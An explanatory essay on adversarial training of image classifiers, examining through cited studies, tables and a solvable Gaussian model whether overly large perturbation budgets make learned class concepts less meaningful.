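# Do adversarially trained classifiers learn less meaningful concepts when the perturbation budget is too large?

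## Adversarial training, the budget and the suspicion about large budgets

Adversarial training is a method for training classifiers, usually neural networks that label images, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not change the label they assign. An ordinary network correctly labels a scan of a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, each a grid of 784 grey pixels. Someone who knows the network's weights can work out whether slightly lightening or darkening each pixel would push the network towards a wrong answer, and can then shift all 784 pixels in the harmful direction at once. The network may now label the image a 3, although a person still reads it as a 7. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

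Small changes can do this because they add up. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixels and every weight is 0.01, shifting one pixel by 0.1 moves the score by only 0.001, but shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 moves it by about 0.78. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a one-step attack that could move each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

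That limit of 0.3 is the budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attack may make to an input. The inputs within the budget of an image form a ball of radius ε around it. Adversarial training teaches the classifier to give every input in the ball the label of the image at its centre. The designer chooses the radius, and a recurring suspicion is that too large a radius makes the learned classes less meaningful.

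### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the correct label. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss anywhere in its ball:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its label, δ for the change to the image and L for the loss. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. The label y stays the same for every δ in the ball, whatever x + δ looks like.

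Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The sign keeps only that direction, α is the step size, and Π projects the result back into the ball. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. For this dataset, they allowed a change of up to 8 on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale and took seven steps of size 2.

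For example, a pixel value of 120 may therefore range from 112 to 128. The attack starts at a random value in that range, say 117. If a higher value keeps raising the loss, five steps bring the pixel to 127. The sixth would take it to 129, so the projection sets it back to 128, where it stays. The attack changes every other pixel value by the same procedure at the same time, while the network's weights stay fixed. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image with its original label. The attack starts again on the next batch of images, against the slightly changed network.

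Lowering the loss at one bad point does not obviously lower the worst loss in the ball. Danskin's theorem guarantees that it does when the loss is smooth and the maximum is found exactly, but neither condition holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) still starts from the same objective and update.

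### Norms and customary budgets

A budget has to be stated with a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value go up or down by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

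ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets limit an attack differently. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attack can change one value by half its range, or every value by slightly more than 2/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets it change every value by 8/255, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

Most experiments use one of a few standard budgets. For MNIST, the standard ℓ∞ budget is 0.3, following Mądry and colleagues. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, set budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. There is less agreement on an ℓ2 budget for ImageNet. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes experiments with models trained at budgets of 1, 3 and 10, and gives a typical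 distance of about 130 between two ImageNet images.

Croce and colleagues took their values from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the ball. Those who are suspicious of large budgets doubt this assumption. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects to 8/255 for a different reason, which is that attacks of that strength alter CIFAR-10 images so much that simple detectors catch nearly all of them. An easily detected attack can still leave a cat looking like a cat, so this objection has little bearing on what the classifier learns.

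The training budget can differ from the test budget. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that training at 1.1 or 1.2 times 8/255 made networks slightly more robust at a test budget of 8/255 in some settings. A training budget slightly above the test budget is therefore a normal tuning choice, and the suspicion concerns larger increases.

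### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly at every point of the ball. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers report the share of images still labelled correctly under every attack they tried. As Croce and colleagues point out, this is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Their leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run one after another.

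In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. The table gives Bunzel's averages for three of the leaderboard's tracks, next to the 2017 result for MNIST, which comes from a PGD attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 1 | 98.8% | 89.3% | Mądry and colleagues |
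| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | Bunzel |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the ℓ∞ track reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. At these budgets, the CIFAR-10 models in that track still lose an average of 7.6 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture.

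Both robust and clean accuracy fall as the training budget grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks keep 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, where guessing among ten classes would score 10%. Part of that drop occurs because the test attacks get stronger along with the training attacks. Clean accuracy is the fairer comparison because the clean test stays the same. *SORA* (2026) reports that networks trained with N-FGSM, a fast method that uses one attack step instead of many, drop from 87.4% clean accuracy at 4/255 to 61.2% at 16/255.

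### Class means, margins and score gaps

Accuracy counts right and wrong answers. Three further quantities describe how the classes lie relative to one another.

A class mean is the average of a class's examples. In pixel space, the mean of all the 7s in MNIST is a blurry 7. We can also average a network's internal features, the numbers it computes before its answer, and these means can behave differently from pixel means. Class means matter here because an attack pushes examples of one class towards others, and a natural guess is that the means then move closer together.

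The margin is the distance from an input to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. For a linear classifier with weights w and labels y of +1 or −1, *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) uses y⟨w, x⟩ / ‖w‖, which is the length of the smallest ℓ2 change that fools the classifier on x. For ℓ∞ changes, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights. If a correctly labelled input has a margin larger than ε, no attack within the budget can change its predicted label, so adversarial training in effect requires a margin of at least ε around every training image.

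The score gap is the difference between the network's output score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class. It is different from the margin, though the two are easy to confuse. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by ten makes every score gap ten times larger, but doesn't change the boundary or any of the margins.

### From accuracy to learned concepts

Early on, Mądry and colleagues took adversarial examples as a sign that networks were "not learning the underlying concepts in a robust manner". *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives the example of a network that was meant to recognise birds but may have learned a "squiggly alien set in imagespace" that excludes obvious birds and includes obvious non-birds. The learned concept, in this sense, is whatever the classifier treats as belonging to a class, which can be seen in the inputs it accepts and the features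 it uses.

Adversarial training seemed to help networks learn more meaningful features. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that the input gradients of robust networks trace edges and shapes that people can recognise, whereas those of ordinary networks look like noise. They argued that people ignore small changes within the perturbation budget, so a network trained to ignore them too will rely on features closer to the ones people use.

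This explanation assumes that the ball contains only changes that people ignore, which is false for a large enough ball. As Mądry and colleagues noted, an attack that may move every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier would then be trained to label the grey square 7 in one step and 3 in another. Even at much smaller budgets, some balls may contain inputs that a person would assign to another class, which is called label conflict.

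The suspicion is that raising the training budget past some value, with everything else fixed, would make the classifier's "cat" correspond less well to what people recognise as a cat, or make its features less useful for other tasks, because training has required the label "cat" for inputs that are not cats. If so, better optimisation, more data or a larger network would not help, because the problem is in the training objective. Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, comes close to this view when he describes a very large budget as "equivalent to a mislabeling of each data point". He trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 127/255, and its test accuracy never rose above 10%. But conflicting labels do not ruin every classifier, since a linear one trained on simple synthetic data, with a budget twenty times the size of the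 class mean, lost almost no accuracy.

Lower accuracy does not necessarily mean that a network has learned less meaningful concepts. A network can lose accuracy because it has stopped using faint patterns that predict the label but that no person would notice, and its concepts may be more recognisable as a result. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) attributes the slightly lower test accuracy of its robust models at 8/255 than at 4/255 to the larger budget leaving the classifier fewer features it can rely on.

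A network can also have good accuracy under attack while its internal features are unstable. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 45 small MNIST networks with three kinds of attack and five budgets. The networks trained against their ℓ∞ attack lost the least accuracy when facing that same attack, but at the three largest budgets their internal features moved the furthest. This disagreement between accuracy and feature stability widened as the budget grew. Some of the disagreement arises because the attacks were not equally strong. At the same nominal ε, an undefended network lost 23 points of accuracy to one of the other attacks and under 6 to the ℓ∞ one. The study does not measure whether anything stayed recognisable, but it is a good reason not to infer the state of the features from accuracy alone.

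### Rival explanations

At least three other things could cause accuracy to fall at large budgets, and more than one may do so in the same experiment. Separating them requires holding the budget fixed and changing something else.

If the cause is failed optimisation, good weights exist but training does not find them, so different starting weights or a better training procedure should fix the classifier at the same budget. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) found such a case on MNIST in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*. Training from random weights fails at 0.4, but training from the weights of a network already robust at 0.3 succeeds. Optimisation can also fail at the usual budgets. The basic fast method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) breaks down in half its runs at 8/255, and with an added safeguard all four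 runs on CIFAR-10 succeed.

The second possible explanation is too little data or capacity. If so, more training images or a larger network should restore performance without any change to the allowed perturbations. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks gave every image the same label when trained with a budget that larger networks handled well. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* shows that, for one family of attacks, adversarial training on few examples can leave a classifier less robust than ordinary training does.

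The third possibility is misleading measurement, where the fault lies in the test. If so, changing only the attack or the measure, while keeping the same trained network, should change the conclusion. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. An attack with that budget can turn every image a uniform grey, which would leave any classifier far below 70%, so the attack used in that test was too weak.

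If the suspicion is correct, the loss of meaning should instead remain in all three experiments. Changing the perturbation balls themselves should help, especially using a smaller radius around images close to another class.

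## When the ball around an image reaches another class

In its strongest form, the suspicion is a geometric fact that holds for every classifier. Suppose an image of a 3 and an image of a 7 are a distance r apart, in the same norm as the budget ε. Their pixel-by-pixel average is exactly r/2 from each, so it lies in both balls once ε reaches r/2. A classifier can give this average only one label, so it makes an error in the ball around the 3 or the ball around the 7.

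When ε is between r/2 and r, a classifier can still label the two original images correctly, because the decision boundary can pass between them. When ε reaches r, the 7 itself lies in the ball around the 3, so a classifier that is right throughout that ball must label the 7 as a 3. Overlap therefore limits robust accuracy once ε reaches r/2, but forces errors on the original images only once ε reaches r.

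Conversely, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that if images of different classes always lie at least 2ε apart, some classifier is correct everywhere within ε of each image. Their classifier picks the class whose nearest possible image is closest to the input. An image of a 3 is at distance 0 from the 3s and at least 2ε from every other class. After a change of size ε, it is still at most ε from the 3s and at least ε from every other class, so the 3s remain nearest, apart from a possible tie at the edge of the ball.

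### A budget of half the pixel range

With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is just enough to turn every image into the same uniform mid-grey, so all the balls share that point. The classifier gives this grey image a single label, which is wrong for every image of any other class, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of images in the largest class. With ten equally common classes the limit is 10%, which a classifier can reach by always outputting the same class.

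The training loss has a similar floor. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. At a budget of 0.5, the worst loss in each ball is at least the loss at mid-grey. The average loss at mid-grey is lowest when the network outputs the class frequencies there, which for ten equally common classes gives ln 10, or about 2.30. A network that has learned nothing and outputs 10% for every class on every input reaches exactly this value, so the objective gives no advantage to a network that distinguishes the classes.

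The failure of Hayes's CIFAR-10 network at 127/255, just short of this point, fits the argument. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a related check on attacks. With an unlimited budget, an attack should succeed on every image, if only by turning it into an image of another class, and an attack that fails this check contains a mistake. (A classifier that gives everything the same label is an exception.)

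But 0.5 is about sixteen times the customary CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The practical question is how far below 0.5 the trouble begins.

### Distances between the classes

Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest training images with different labels and found it to be 0.737 in MNIST and 0.212, or 54/255, in CIFAR-10. The balls around images from different classes therefore start to overlap at budgets of about 0.37 for MNIST and 27/255 for CIFAR-10. The customary budgets, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, are below these values, and so is 16/255 for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues concluded that the accuracy lost at customary budgets comes from current training methods, and that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict.

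The main argument against the suspicion depends on how well the collected images represent all possible ones. Adding images to a collection can lower the smallest distance but never raise it. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports smallest ℓ∞ distances of 0.88 for 10,000 MNIST images and 0.27 for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, both larger than the values for the full training sets. Images outside the training sets could be closer still. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers every image a class could contain, while they measured only actual data, but they argue that such close images are rare enough not to appear in the test sets.

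*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), a study of image corruptions rather than worst-case attacks, compared the best training budget with the limit at which the balls around training images of different classes meet. On CIFAR-10, the best budget was less than a fifth of that limit, and on a two-dimensional dataset it was about twice the limit. If overlap between training images were the only cause of lost accuracy, accuracy should not fall until the balls meet, so something else determines the best budget. Either the balls contain images of other classes that are not in the dataset, or one of the rival explanations is correct.

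### The critical radius R*

Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, looked for trouble in the space between the collected images. For each training image x, they take its nearest neighbours x₁, …, x_d from another class, where d is the number of values in an image (3,072 for CIFAR-10). They then find the weighted average of these neighbours that lies closest to x:

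r′ = min over w of ‖x − Σ wᵢxᵢ‖₂, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1

The critical radius R* is the smallest r′ over all images and all other classes. R is the smallest distance between two images of different classes, so balls around training images of different classes first touch when their radius is R/2.

The distance r′ is at most the distance to the nearest neighbour, because the allowed averages include one that puts all the weight on that neighbour. It can also be much smaller. For example, if an image is at (0, 1) and its two neighbours are at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), each neighbour is about 3.16 away. Their average, (0, 0), is only 1 away, which is less than half that distance (1.58). Similarly, a blurry, low-contrast photograph can lie close to an average of many others without lying close to any one of them.

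The table gives the values Kienitz and colleagues calculated in the ℓ2 norm. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing.

| Dataset | R | R/2 | R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 1.577 | 0.788 | 0.255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.751 | 1.375 | 0.578 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.599 | 0.799 | 0.906 |
| MNIST | 2.398 | 1.199 | 1.654 |

R* is below R/2 for SVHN and CIFAR-10 but above it for the two simpler datasets, where R/2 remains the tighter limit. R* probably exceeds R/2 on those datasets because averaging sharp digits or garments produces grey blurs, which are far from any sharp image.

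A small R* means a label conflict only if the average shows another class or nothing recognisable, because the training label is then wrong there. If the average still shows the original class, a robust classifier only needs a more complicated boundary. Kienitz and colleagues looked at the 132 CIFAR-10 averages that lie within R/2 of their original image. Most were strongly blurred versions of the original with no clear object. Four adversarially trained networks assigned the original label to 79% to 94% of them, while ordinarily trained networks with the same designs did so for 50% to 62%. Three of the four robust networks were also much less confident than their ordinary counterparts, which is reasonable for images this blurred.

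To test the effect of training beyond R*, Kienitz and colleagues added such averages to the ordinary training data, rather than running adversarial training at a series of budgets. In one CIFAR-10 experiment they added 26,608 averages, each less than half as far from its original image as the nearest neighbour was. Test accuracy fell, though training accuracy did not, when the averages had the original image's label, as they would in adversarial training, but it rose when they had the neighbours' label. On SVHN, test accuracy fell with either label.

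The networks trained with the original labels also became better at handling added noise and worse at handling some kinds of blur. Their accuracy rose from 52.1% to 60.0% under Gaussian noise and fell from 69.1% to 64.7% under defocus blur. Kienitz and colleagues suggest that the extra images push the network towards superficial textures. The blur results only partly support this, since accuracy under Gaussian blur rose from 32.4% to 42.3%.

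The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, 0.5, is just below R*. For the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Kienitz and colleagues calculated that changing 340 pixel values by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length greater than R*. However, such a perturbation reaches the blurred average only if it points in the right direction and no single value has to move by more than 8/255. The calculation shows that a conflict is possible at 8/255, but not how often one occurs.

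### Images that people would label differently

A more direct approach is to look inside the ball for images that people assign to another class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) did this for MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Their program takes a test digit, finds a training digit of another class that resembles it after a slight shift or rotation, and changes the test digit to look more like the training digit, within the budget. They also altered some digits by hand. They asked people to label the results and counted an altered digit as a success when more than 70% agreed that it showed a different digit from the original.

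| ℓ∞ budget | Method | Altered digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.3, the balls around MNIST training images of different classes do not overlap, yet about a quarter of the digits could be changed within that budget so that most raters see a different digit. So the separation Yang and colleagues measured does not guarantee that a ball contains only one class.

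Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network mathematically guaranteed to give the original image's correct label throughout a ball of radius 0.4 around 87% of test images. On altered digits within that radius, it agreed with people on 60% of those altered by the program and only 12% of those altered by people. The guarantee is valid, but it causes these errors because the network must keep labeling a 3 as a 3 even after it has been changed into a 5. If "meaningful" means agreeing with people, this is strong evidence that a large budget can make a learned concept less meaningful. Smaller budgets can also do damage, since even networks robust only to changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these altered digits than undefended networks.

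Pixel norms do not measure what people see. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a change of ℓ2 norm 19. Random noise of the same norm left the goldfinch plainly visible. A ball large enough to include the noisy goldfinch also includes the pineapple, so no single radius is right for both. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that leave a network's label the same, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over to these large ones.

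For CIFAR-10, most of the evidence near the usual budget consists of examples. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, show a training image of a bird whose 8/255 ball contains images of deer. These deer images are not in the training set, so the example is consistent with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. A classifier that output "bird" throughout this ball would mislabel them. Balaji and colleagues also show some ambiguous training images that turn into a visibly different class at 16/255, and some clear ones that hardly change. This difference led them to give each image its own radius.

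Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, came to a similar judgement by inspecting attacked images. They consider perturbations of 8/255 imperceptible on CIFAR-10. At 16/255, some images look partly altered and others do not, and at 32/255 the perturbations often change the label a person would give. In one example, a frog attacked at 16/255 looks partly like a deer, but training still requires the label "frog".

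Contrast explains part of the difference between images. At 16/255, an attack can darken a bright region by 16 levels and brighten a dark one by 16, so it can erase any edge of up to 32 levels. A pale bird against a pale sky may have few edges stronger than that, while a black cat on snow has many. Addepalli and colleagues found that low-contrast images changed class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones.

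Label conflict has also been blamed for the lower clean accuracy of networks trained at 16/255. With PGD training, raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced clean accuracy from 81.1% to 64.9% and raised accuracy under a strong 16/255 attack from 15.8% to 26.7%, as one would expect if the larger ball contained more conflicts. But with TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between the network's outputs on the original and the attacked image, the same increase in training budget reduced accuracy under the 16/255 attack from 19.3% to 10.1%, when training at 16/255 should have improved it. Label conflict cannot easily explain that fall, and failed optimisation or poor generalisation may be involved.

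### What people saw in the attacked images

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted such cases at the customary budget of 8/255. They trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. The attack succeeded on the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4, which can also process images, sorted each attacked image into one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the unaltered versions, and their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images.

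Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, most raters made the same wrong choice as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive because they appear to show another class. The remaining 61%, or about 440, were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

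The invalid images make up about 7% of the test set. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human accuracy on all 10,000 images would be about 90%. Their projected accuracy for ever larger networks and datasets levels off near the same figure.

The count could be too high or too low. Three raters from the research team are a small and unusual sample. The rule applies only to the attacked image, so a photograph that was already unclear before the attack can count as invalid. But AutoAttack searches for inputs that fool the network, not inputs that people would relabel, and nobody rated the 7,371 images on which it failed. The balls around some of those images may still contain inputs that people would relabel.

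Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, attacked a classifier that combines predictions made at several image resolutions, keeping every change within 8/255. One successful attack made the classifier label a house as a road, and another made it label the sea as a mountain. When Fort showed the two images to a lecture audience with a short list of classes, the audience mostly chose the same wrong labels. The test was informal, with only two images and few options, so it also supports the claim that 8/255 can change what people see but doesn't show how often this happens.

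### Random labels, empty images and images of another class

The phrase "the training data turn into noise" can mean at least three different things, and they have different effects on a learned concept.

Random labels have no connection to the images, so a photograph of a cat may be labeled "ship". But in adversarial training, whatever remains of the original image is still paired with the original label. Such a systematic connection can be enough to learn from, as it was for Hayes's linear classifier.

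An image with no class content, such as mid-grey or a heavy blur, can lie in the balls around images from several classes and receive a different label in each. The network then does best by spreading its probability over those classes. This need not make its concept of a cat less recognisable, since a person could not name the image either. However, blurred images lowered test accuracy in the experiments by Kienitz and colleagues.

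A perturbed image that shows another class damages the meaning of learned concepts more than a blurred one does. If the ball around a bird image contains an image of a deer, the network is trained to label that image "bird" and similar images elsewhere in the dataset "deer". It must either separate the two deer on grounds that a person would not use or get one of them wrong. Kienitz and colleagues count both blurred images and images of another class as label noise. The human study counts them separately, as ambiguous and deceptive images, and found more ambiguous ones at 8/255.

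### When the attack finds the conflict

An image in the ball that looks like another class affects the weights only if the attack produces it. Each training step uses only one altered version of an image. The ball around a 3 may contain a convincing 5, but if the attack always produces a speckled 3, the network never trains on that 5 with the label "3".

Where the attack stops depends on the network. The attack moves towards inputs with a high loss, and an ordinary network has many of these close to the original image, most of which still look like the original to a person. Adversarial training lowers the loss on these inputs, so the attack has to add features that the network now associates with another class. In a robust network, these are more often the features that people use. A perfect attack would find the 5 precisely when the network classifies it as a 5, because its loss under the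 label "3" is then high.

Addepalli and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model from Tsipras and colleagues. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y about 90% of the time and stands for what a person looks at. Many weak features each have mean αy, where α is small, and standard deviation 1. An ordinary classifier adds up the weak features, so an attack can fool it by shifting each one by 2α, which reverses the sign of their means while the strong feature barely changes. A robust classifier relies on the strong feature, so an attack has to change that feature to fool it, which also changes the label a person would give.

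Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this on people. They altered photographs of animals using four ImageNet networks of the same design, one trained ordinarily and three trained adversarially with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Online participants saw each altered photograph for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories. When the alterations had an ℓ2 norm of 30, those made with the ordinary network hardly affected participants' answers. When they were made with the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal.

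Images made with the network trained at 3 changed more answers than those made with the networks trained at 1 or 10, so the effect did not keep growing with the training budget. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time with the networks trained at 3 and at 10, against roughly 11% by chance. A change of length 30 is ten times the training budget of 3, so the experiment shows what attacks on robust networks look like to people, but not that such images occur in the training balls.

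Bartoldson and colleagues give one example in which their ten-step training attack turned a photograph of a horse into something that could be either a horse or a dog, while the label remained "horse". They do not report how often this happens. If the explanation above is right, such conflicts should become more common as training succeeds, and a larger network or more data could expose more of them at the same budget.

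### Limiting the ball to the nearest image

One reply is that the conflict comes from how researchers define the ball. Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, limit the attack to inputs that are within ε of the original image and also closer to it than to any other image in the dataset. The inputs that meet this second condition form the image's Voronoi cell, and the cells of different images never overlap.

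In their example, class A has a point at (1, 1) and class B has one at (2, 1). With an ordinary ℓ2 budget of 1, each point lies in the ball around the other, so a classifier that is right throughout one ball must get the other point wrong. With the added limit, attacks on either point must stop short of the line halfway between them. A classifier with its boundary on that line is right everywhere the attacks can reach, however large ε becomes. The added limit has no effect when ε is less than half the smallest distance between any two data points.

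This answers the r/2 and mid-grey arguments for a fixed set of images, but it does not solve the problem with the bird. A deer that is not in the dataset and is closer to the bird than to any other image still falls inside the bird's cell and keeps the label "bird". Kim and colleagues set aside new images and prove that, at an unlimited budget, the best classifier under their definition copies the label of the nearest training image. Such a classifier is only as meaningful as the distance it uses, and Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

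## Class means and margins in a model that can be solved

We have no formula for how photographs of cats or birds are distributed, so nobody knows the best robust classifier for them. If the data are instead two clouds of random points, a short calculation gives the best robust classifier at every perturbation budget. The calculation assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so any loss of accuracy comes from the training objective.

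In the simplest case, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an example is x = yμ plus noise, so the class means are μ and −μ. The noise in each coordinate is independent and Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. Each coordinate is a feature, and a feature is strong if its mean μⱼ is large compared with σ.

### The best robust weights

A linear classifier computes the score ⟨w, x⟩ and predicts its sign. An ℓ∞ attack may move every feature by up to ε. It does the most harm by moving each feature against the sign of its weight, which lowers y⟨w, x⟩ by ε|wⱼ|. Over all features, this adds up to:

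min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of y⟨w, x + δ⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attack fails when the right-hand side stays positive. Since y⟨w, x⟩ follows a bell curve with mean ⟨w, μ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, the share of examples on which the attack fails is

robust accuracy = Φ( (⟨w, μ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

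If every μⱼ is positive, negative weights only lower the numerator, so we can leave them out and write the numerator as the sum of wⱼ(μⱼ − ε). A feature with μⱼ below ε should get zero weight, because the attack can push its average past zero to the other class's side, which makes its term negative. For the remaining features, the fraction is largest when the weights are proportional to μⱼ − ε. The best robust weights are therefore the class mean with ε subtracted from every coordinate and any negative results set to zero, which statisticians call soft-thresholding. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) proved in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that these are the best linear weights even when one class is more common than the other.

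A neural network could not do better on this problem. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) contains a proof that also covers non-linear classifiers. An attacker can ignore the classifier and move every example towards the other class, by ε in each strong feature and by μⱼ in each feature weaker than ε. The two class distributions keep their shape, but their means shrink to the soft-thresholded values. No classifier can separate the shifted distributions more accurately than the best ordinary classifier for them, and the linear classifier above already matches that accuracy under attack.

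### A worked example

Let σ = 1, and let the feature means in μ be 1 for one feature, 0.5 for another and 0.1 for a hundred more. The hundred weak features together carry as much information as the strongest one, because the information depends on the sum of the squared means, and 100 × 0.1² = 1². The table gives the best weights for four training budgets. The last two columns give the margin of the class mean in each norm.

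| Training budget | Non-zero weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.6 | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0.5, and 0.1 a hundred times | 93% | 77% | 0.1% | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.9, 0.4 | 87% | 84% | 63% | 1.12 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.7, 0.2 | 86% | 84% | 64% | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 84% | 82% | 66% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the loss in clean accuracy comes at the first step, when the classifier drops the hundred weak features. Training at 0.3 or 0.6 gives no benefit against an attack of 0.1, even though training at 0.6 also makes the classifier stop using the second feature. Against an attack of 0.6, the largest training budget works best.

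The classifier makes the same predictions at every training budget from 0.5 to just below 1, because it uses only the strongest feature and the size of that feature's weight does not change the predictions. At a budget of 1 every weight reaches zero, because an attack can then move both class means to the same point, just as a large enough attack on images can turn them all mid-grey. As the budget grows, the classifier therefore loses the weaker features one after another but keeps the full signal from the strongest until the budget reaches 1.

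Whether this makes the learned concept more or less meaningful depends on the features. If the strongest feature is the outline of a ship and the weak ones are faint pixel patterns, the robust classifier relies on features closer to what people recognise. But strength here means only how much a feature's pixel values differ between the classes. The blue water around the ship might be a stronger feature than the outline, in which case a classifier trained with a large budget would use the water and ignore the outline.

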